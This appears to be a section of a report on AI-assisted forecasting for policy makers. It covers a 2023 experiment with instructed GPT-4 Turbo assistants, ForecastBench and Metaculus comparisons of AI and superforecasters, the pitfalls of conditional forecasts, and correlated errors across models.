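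Norway's defence research institute has published accuracy results from a government forecasting tournament that included no training. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* reports that 1,375 people, some of them recruited through the armed forces' internal networks, answered 240 questions over three years. The questions took 521 days to resolve on average, about four times as long as the Good Judgment Project's. As in that project, a small group did much better than the rest. Relative to other participants, its members were about as accurate as the project's superforecasters had been in their first forecasts on each question. This suggests that selection can find good forecasters on questions lasting a year or two without training them. Because the tournament included no training, it could not test the benefits of training, although the article says it did not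 corroborate them.

The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Collaborative Intelligence* that earlier US intelligence tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that were more relevant to policy. It recommends a new government pilot and names RAND's forecasting programme, which is now closed, as one that could run it.

Of the courses for officials and analysts described so far, only Friedman's two-minute lesson had a randomly chosen control group, and it tested participants mostly on facts. None of these programmes appears to have randomly assigned people to training and scored them on AI questions. The closest experiment gave people an AI assistant instead of a course, and one of its six questions was about AI.

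### An assistant with a superforecaster's instructions

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed the 991 who passed an attention check and used the assistant they were given. Participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the number of AI papers appearing on a preprint site that month. They had to send the assistant at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

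The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. The researchers instructed one of these to behave like a superforecaster by starting from comparison classes, breaking problems into parts, weighing evidence on both sides and giving ranges. These instructions resemble a short forecasting course. They instructed the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

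The table gives average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question | AI papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. If an assistant helps as much with deliberately bad instructions as with good ones, the forecasting advice may not explain the improvement. But a question about the bitcoin network's computing power distorted the comparison. Some participants seem to have confused computing power with bitcoin's price. The biased assistant produced much higher forecasts, which happened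 to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided on this second analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs replication.

When the researchers asked the assistants directly about the number of AI papers, the superforecasting assistant's answer was 55% too low and the biased assistant's was about four times too high. Oddly, people who used either one still did better on this question than the control group. Perhaps even a poor estimate helped people who didn't know whether to expect hundreds of papers or thousands. An AI researcher would already know the rough number and might gain much less, although the experiment found no sign that better forecasters benefited less than worse ones.

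These percentages can't be compared with the Good Judgment Project's 6% to 12%, because they measure errors in numerical estimates, while the project measured Brier scores. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people forecast with an assistant than alone. An assistant may help only while people are using it, and the experiment didn't test whether they made better forecasts on their own afterwards, which is what a course is meant to achieve.

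### What it means to match a superforecaster

AI systems have improved greatly since that experiment. Schoenegger and colleagues note that in an earlier tournament, GPT-4 had not significantly outperformed a forecaster who always answers 50%. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. These included systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and a specialist firm, Cassi AI, whose system ranked highest.

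ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Its "dataset" questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. It scores systems on an index that Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains with two reference points. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford's examples fit the formula

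index = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is a Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale, adjusted for how hard the questions were. When Harford wrote, superforecasters stood at 68.9 and the best AI system at 68.8, which both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people scored 62.8, or about 0.138. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61, slightly worse than ordinary people, so an official who opens a general-purpose chatbot may not get forecasts as good as the leading entries'. That may change soon, since Alexander puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialized ones.

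A system can be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters without being as accurate as they are. For Cassi's system, the institute reports a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

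Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, complains that a system can do well by repeating the price, and points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, finds that 442 scored worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good market is a reasonable way to forecast an election, but it helps much less with forecasting an AI catastrophe in 2070, for which no market has a trustworthy price.

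Metaculus avoids some of these difficulties by having professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions during the same season. Its spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all about events that would resolve between January and May. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares the two sides with a head-to-head score, which for a yes/no question is

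score = 100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and h is the probability that the human team gave. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
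| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead was not close to statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Choosing the right bots also mattered a lot, since a team of the ten best scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

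Some sceptics have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he wrote that he now thinks they are close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.

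ForecastBench and Metaculus test AI systems working alone. An official who consults an AI system might ignore good advice, accept bad advice or ask the wrong question. Repeating the 2023 experiment with current systems and policy staff would therefore be more informative than another leaderboard. The new experiment could also include one group that takes a forecasting course and another that takes the course and uses an AI assistant.

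### Questions about what a policy would do

An assistant as accurate as a superforecaster would help policy staff with short-run questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores or company revenue. It could look up the latest result and the history of similar tests in seconds. But officials mostly want to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander discussed the open problems with people at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026. The first he lists is conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on these questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people Alexander spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and they expected a better measurement within months.

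Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead an official. Suppose a law requiring safety tests would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, but governments are much more likely to pass it after a serious accident, when the danger is already high. The forecast could then show a higher risk if the law passes than if it doesn't, and the official could wrongly conclude that the law increases the risk.

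| | Serious accident | No serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law then passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

The correct forecast is a 3.3% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and a 1.9% chance if it doesn't. An official who compared the two would conclude that the law was dangerous, although it halves the risk in every case.

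The remedy is to forecast each column separately and, within each, compare the risk with and without the law. A real decision might involve ten such complications, which makes 1,024 combinations. No human forecaster would work through them all, but Alexander points out that an AI system could do so at modest cost. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

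Early evidence comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI systems forecast the results of experiments from plans that researchers had registered in advance, using 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The systems predicted average effects well, and their uncertainty ranges were fairly well calibrated and wider for effects that were harder to predict. Such forecasts are closer to what officials need than election forecasts are, because experiments isolate the effect of a policy. But the systems could draw on decades of similar economic experiments, and nobody can run an experiment on whether a law prevents an AI catastrophe.

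### Asking AI systems about AI

AI forecasters, like human ones, may be worse at predicting AI progress than other subjects. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. But some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasting AI poses any special problem.

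In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. The review covers a single period of rapid progress, which was bound to favour people who expected it. Still, if superforecasters have been the least accurate specialists on this subject, an assistant that only matches them may need correcting.

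Consulting several AI systems might seem a good safeguard. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If three forecasters are about equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their answers multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + 2r) / 3

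With r = 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance. With r = 0.2, which is in the range Spiro gives for people, it removes about 53%. A policy team would therefore gain more from asking two colleagues than from asking two more chatbots, provided that the colleagues are as accurate as the chatbots and haven't all consulted the same chatbot.

Spiro concludes that the models share the same failings, but the correlation between their errors exaggerates how much they do. The study defines an error as the probability minus the outcome, so when something surprising happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, much as Friedman's officials were too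 ready to believe the statement in front of them. Spiro did not detect a spread of such biases to Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

Harford worries that people who ask a chatbot for a forecast lose the benefits of making one themselves. Forecasting makes experts and decision makers think through a problem together, and Harford cites research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. For AI risk the loss could be serious, because there is no outcome to check the chatbot's number against and an official has to rely on the reasoning behind it.

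Harford is also uneasy about forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. This concern is strongest when the subject is AI, because Google DeepMind and xAI, whose entries are among the leaders on ForecastBench, also build the systems whose dangers an official might ask about. Such a company has an interest in reassuring answers, and its model could pick up a bias from its training even if nobody intended one. An excellent record on elections and oil prices would not reveal that bias, since a model could be accurate on every question that resolves and still give an estimate of extinction risk that is far too low or too high. If an assistant puts the risk at 0.1%, the official should at least ask which comparison classes and steps produced that figure, and have someone without a stake in the company check them.
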